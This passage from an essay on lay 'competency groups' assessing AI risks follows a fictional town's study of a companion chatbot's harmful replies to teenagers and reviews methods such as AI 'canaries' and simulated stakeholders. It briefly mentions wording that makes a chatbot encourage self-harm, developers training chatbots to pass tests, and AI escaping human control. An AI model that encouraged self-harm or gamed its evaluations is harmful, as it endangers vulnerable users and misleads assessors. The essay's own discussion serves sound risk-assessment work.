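For someone who has three conversations a day, it is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%. More than half of the daily users in the survey talked to chatbots several times a day or more.

The company's 2% may be accurate, but it is the risk of one conversation, while the group estimated the risk to a regular user over a month. Any statistician could have done the calculation, but it needed someone who knew how the town's teenagers used the app to supply the figure of 30 conversations a month.

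The statistician then questions the assumption of independence. If the average is 2% per conversation, 100 nightly users will have about 60 harmful conversations a month between them, however these are distributed. But the number of users who have at least one depends heavily on the pattern:

| Pattern, with an average of 2% per conversation | Users with at least one harmful reply in a month |
|---|---|
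| The same 2% of users get one in every conversation, and nobody else does | 2% |
| A tenth of users face an 11% chance each time, and the rest face 1% | 33% |
| Everyone faces an independent 2% chance each time | 45% |
| Nobody gets more than one | 60% |

The counsellor thinks the 33% pattern is the most realistic, because a lonely or depressed teenager is more likely to raise the subjects on which the chatbot fails. In that case, the overall chance of getting a harmful reply within a month falls from 45% to 33%, but the chance is about 97% for the vulnerable tenth and 26% for the others. If the group published only the average, readers would not see this difference.

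The chatbot's memory is another reason to doubt that harmful replies occur independently. A chatbot that has stored a user's expressions of despair one night may refer to them the next, so harmful replies may cluster. Members can test for this by simulating months of use, each with 30 linked conversations and the memory switched on. A hundred months would produce 3,000 conversations, which would take 100 hours to read once at two minutes each, or just under eight hours per member. If 33 of the 100 months contained a harmful reply, the true share of months with one would probably be between about 25% and 43%.

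Someone, or more likely another AI model, has to play the teenager in these months and reply to the chatbot. The eighteen-year-olds can judge whether the replies sound like anyone they know, but the replies are still a guess about how real users behave.

The group's own figures also measure exposure to harmful replies, not injury to children. Many teenagers would laugh at a bad reply, and a few might act on it. The bench cannot show how many would act on it, or how often the app kept someone from doing something worse. The psychologist can draw on clinical research to address both questions.

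### The public report

In May, members use the bench to compare remedies, and invite the company, the campaigners and the head teachers to criticise a draft. Suppose they find that clearing the chatbot's memory every night reduces the share of months with a harmful reply from 33% to 12%. Blocking the app at school, the measure that began the dispute, would do very little, because the youth worker's sessions suggest most of the worrying conversations happen at home after 10 p.m.

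In July, the group agrees on a report containing the figures, the scoring rules and the conversations that are safe to publish. The report also sets out both sides of a disagreement that more testing would not resolve, because it is about how bad a false alarm would be compared with a missed harm. The father would restrict the app even if serious harm were unlikely, while the mother thinks that losing it could be worse for children like her son. The report therefore leaves the decision to the schools and the council. At a public event, adults can try the test bench.

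Before the first meeting, the organiser obtained a written promise from the council and the schools to answer each recommendation within three months. The company declined to make the same promise, so the most promising recommendation, the one about memory, depends on persuading the company or on action by a regulator.

### Closed models and short-lived products

The fictional engineer had control over the app's settings, which a real company could refuse to give. Members could still open ordinary accounts, but they might be unable to switch off the chatbot's memory, and the company could change the system during the assessment. The group could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and give it a similar character. It would then have full control of a system that stays the same, but its findings would describe a substitute. The group could look for patterns in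 the substitute and check the most important ones on the real app.

The group could also ask for access on terms like those METR has negotiated with Anthropic. But if it needed a company's permission to publish, it might lose the residents' trust. At Pickering, that trust depended on the researchers' independence from the Environment Agency.

Even if a competency group had full access, an AI product and the company behind it could change a lot within a year. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named a buyer for its platform, brand and AI models in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), though the sale still needed a court's approval. The 51 days between these events were fewer than the usual gap between two meetings at Pickering. According to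 凤凰网, Disney offered jobs to 66 of Character.AI's roughly 86 employees in September, and only 18 full-time staff remained when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. A group that started in September could have lost most of the people able to answer its questions before its second meeting.

Meeting every fortnight would help, but members would have less time to learn and the engineer would have less time to rebuild the bench. A better remedy is to make tests that can be reused when the product changes. The group could save its conversations and scoring rules, run them on each new version and meet for an evening to look at what has changed. Someone would have to be paid to maintain the tests, which would slowly go out of date as slang and habits changed. A developer that saw the conversations could also train its chatbot to pass the tests. Keeping half of the conversations secret would make this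 harder, but outsiders would have to take that half of the evidence on trust.

### Dangerous details and distant users

A flood group can publish everything it learns about a river, but the chatbot group might discover something unsafe to publish, such as wording that reliably makes the app encourage self-harm. It could report the fault to the company privately and publish only how often it occurs. Readers could not then check the claim themselves, though the university could let qualified researchers inspect the evidence.

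This remedy would not be enough for a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack, because lay members should probably not see detailed test results. They could help work out who would be hurt and which precautions people would accept, while specialists with security clearance did the testing. But unlike Pickering's residents, the lay members could not question the data, so the exercise would be closer to consultation than to the co-production of knowledge.

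When harms cross borders, one town's group may find nothing that applies to a user in Lagos or Seoul. Organisers could run groups in ten countries, all using the same test bench, with local members writing the conversations in their own languages. A fault that appeared in all ten would probably lie in the app itself, while a fault in only one might depend on local language or customs. At Pickering's prices, ten groups would cost up to £1.1 million, before inflation and translation, and they would have no single council to report to.

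### Catastrophes nobody has lived through

Pickering's residents could correct a flood map because they remembered where the water had been, but nobody has comparable memories of an AI system escaping human control. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, a call for contributions to a conference panel, Bland, Sundaram and Avin argue that such distant and uncertain threats can leave people paralysed, even though any response has to happen now, in particular institutions and communities. They plan to demonstrate practical exercises to address this.

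The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* suggests that the paralysis arises partly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to connect with extinction. They worry more about AI when the subject is a nearer harm, such as losing a job. The paper's advice is for campaigners, and a risk assessor who followed it too closely would study whatever worries people most, which may not be what is most dangerous.

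A competency group could start with the local effects of an AI risk. Its members might ask what would happen if an AI-assisted attack shut down the town's waterworks for five days. A retired pump operator might know that the water company had removed the manual controls, and a care worker might know which patients would need help on the first day. Their answers would improve the estimate of how bad the attack would be, but not of how likely it is.

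Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, a chapter first published in 2021, propose a way to combine experts' knowledge of what is coming with public debate about what to do. Miners once used canaries to warn them of bad air, and the chapter describes how to find similar warning signs in AI research:

1. Experts list milestones, the abilities that AI would need before a feared event could happen.
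2. They draw a causal graph of the milestones, with an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. They look for a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that acts as a bottleneck for an important later step. That milestone is the canary.

One of their examples is voter manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what limits them, and they might answer that voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot. Experts in machine learning, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the abilities a more convincing bot would need, and officials would watch for progress on the one that would make most of the others possible. When they saw that progress, citizens likely to be affected would discuss with specialists what to do next.

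Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype. In their other example, on AI that matches an average adult at economically important tasks, they drew the map themselves from interviews with 25 experts, instead of having a group of experts argue over it. Chatbots have improved so much since 2021 that anyone using the voter example today would need a new map. Such rapid progress is a problem for the method, which needs a delay between the warning and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that the delay may sometimes be short, and that a good map could speed up dangerous research by showing scientists what to work on next.

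Cremer and Whittlestone recommend setting a low threshold for calling something a canary, because watching a false sign does less harm than missing a real one. This follows from the threshold rule if false alarms take little effort to check, as they do when a few analysts read research papers. A public meeting takes more time and money, and they point out that public attention and funding for deliberation are limited. If nine in ten meetings were false alarms, people would stop coming. It would make more sense to have a low threshold for monitoring and a higher one for involving the public.

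Lay members could contribute most at the beginning and end of this process. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that citizens might help to choose the events to worry about, a step their method leaves out. That choice depends on values, as Cremer and Kemp argue. Lay members could also help to set the threshold for an alarm and plan the response in advance. Those with relevant experience could suggest milestones. The pump operator, for example, might explain what still protects the waterworks. Lay members could add little to the arrows between technical abilities, except by asking the experts to justify them.

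### Simulated stakeholders

Recruiting real people is costly, so an organiser might want to simulate them instead. In September 2026, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia) tested a tool that does this, using a companion chatbot as its example.

The tool starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people who affect the chatbot or might be affected by it. The model then plays those people too, and the list grows to include parents, pharmacists and mental health researchers. The tool links these simulated stakeholders in a network, and each reads its neighbours' ideas before suggesting risks of its own. The best results came from a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters and a few links between them. The tool then ranks each risk by the network position of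 the stakeholder who raised it. The top-ranked risks were most novel when the ranking favoured stakeholders who connect otherwise separate groups.

The benchmark was 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had thought of in eight workshops. Outside experts rated the risks, and the tool's best version scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.32 for a single language model and 2.98 for simulated stakeholders without the network.

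However, only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched anything the systems produced, and Zhou and colleagues based the comparison on those matches. The comparison therefore could not credit the tool for a risk that no practitioner had thought of, or penalise it for the 136 that every system had missed. Risks that were already known could also be rated as novel. The simulated parent's warning about over-reliance on the chatbot got the top score of 5, though members of the public had ranked over-reliance first in the 2023 exercise.

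The researchers then tested whether the tool could help real people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams. Five teams read a list of risks from the practitioners and six read a list from the tool. Each team then started from the chatbot and repeatedly asked what would happen next. Teams with the tool's list thought of 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the difference came entirely from later, more indirect ones.

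This is encouraging, but 11 teams is a small sample, and the researchers counted the risks without checking how good they were. Some of the benefit may also have come from easier reading, because the tool's list used plain sentences about missing the signs that a user is in danger, while the practitioners' list included phrases such as "parasocial relationships" and "a single meta-culture". Since every team had a list, the experiment cannot show whether either list was better than none.

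Zhou and colleagues warn against using the tool to replace real participants. They say simulated people may be "algorithmic caricatures" of marginalised communities, and that nobody should give a regulator the output as a substitute for evidence from the people concerned. A simulated youth worker could not have known when the fictional town's teenagers opened the app, because nobody had written it down.

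The tool could still be useful before and during a competency group. If a simulated pharmacist raised a serious risk, the organiser would have a reason to look for a real pharmacist. Members could also read the tool's list at their first meeting, after writing down their own concerns so that the list did not influence them. The main drawback would be the time they spent discussing plausible risks that nobody in the town had encountered.

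### Compared with a citizens' assembly

The town could have held a citizens' assembly instead. It would have produced a different kind of answer:

| | Competency group | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight volunteers with relevant experience and five researchers | Perhaps 50 residents, chosen by lottery |
| Time | Six meetings over a year | A few weekends |
| Evidence | Members produce some of it themselves | Members hear it from witnesses |
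| Suitable question | How often does the app give harmful replies, to whom and why? | How much risk should the town accept in return for the app's benefits? |
| Main weakness | It has no claim to speak for the town | It may accept a misleading figure |

An assembly that heard only from the company might have spent its weekends debating whether 2% was acceptable. Its members would probably not have found the problem with that figure themselves. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 make up 6% of the town, so a lottery that included them would select about three. If 12% of teenagers have asked a chatbot for emotional support, there is about a two in three chance that none of those three has.

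The competency group could correct the figure and show who faces the most risk, but it would have no mandate to restrict the app. If the town could afford both the group and the assembly, the group should work first and the assembly should use its report as evidence. Group members could testify, and the assembly could question the father and the mother separately before advising the council. Holding both would require a second budget and take several more months, during which the company might release a new version of the app.
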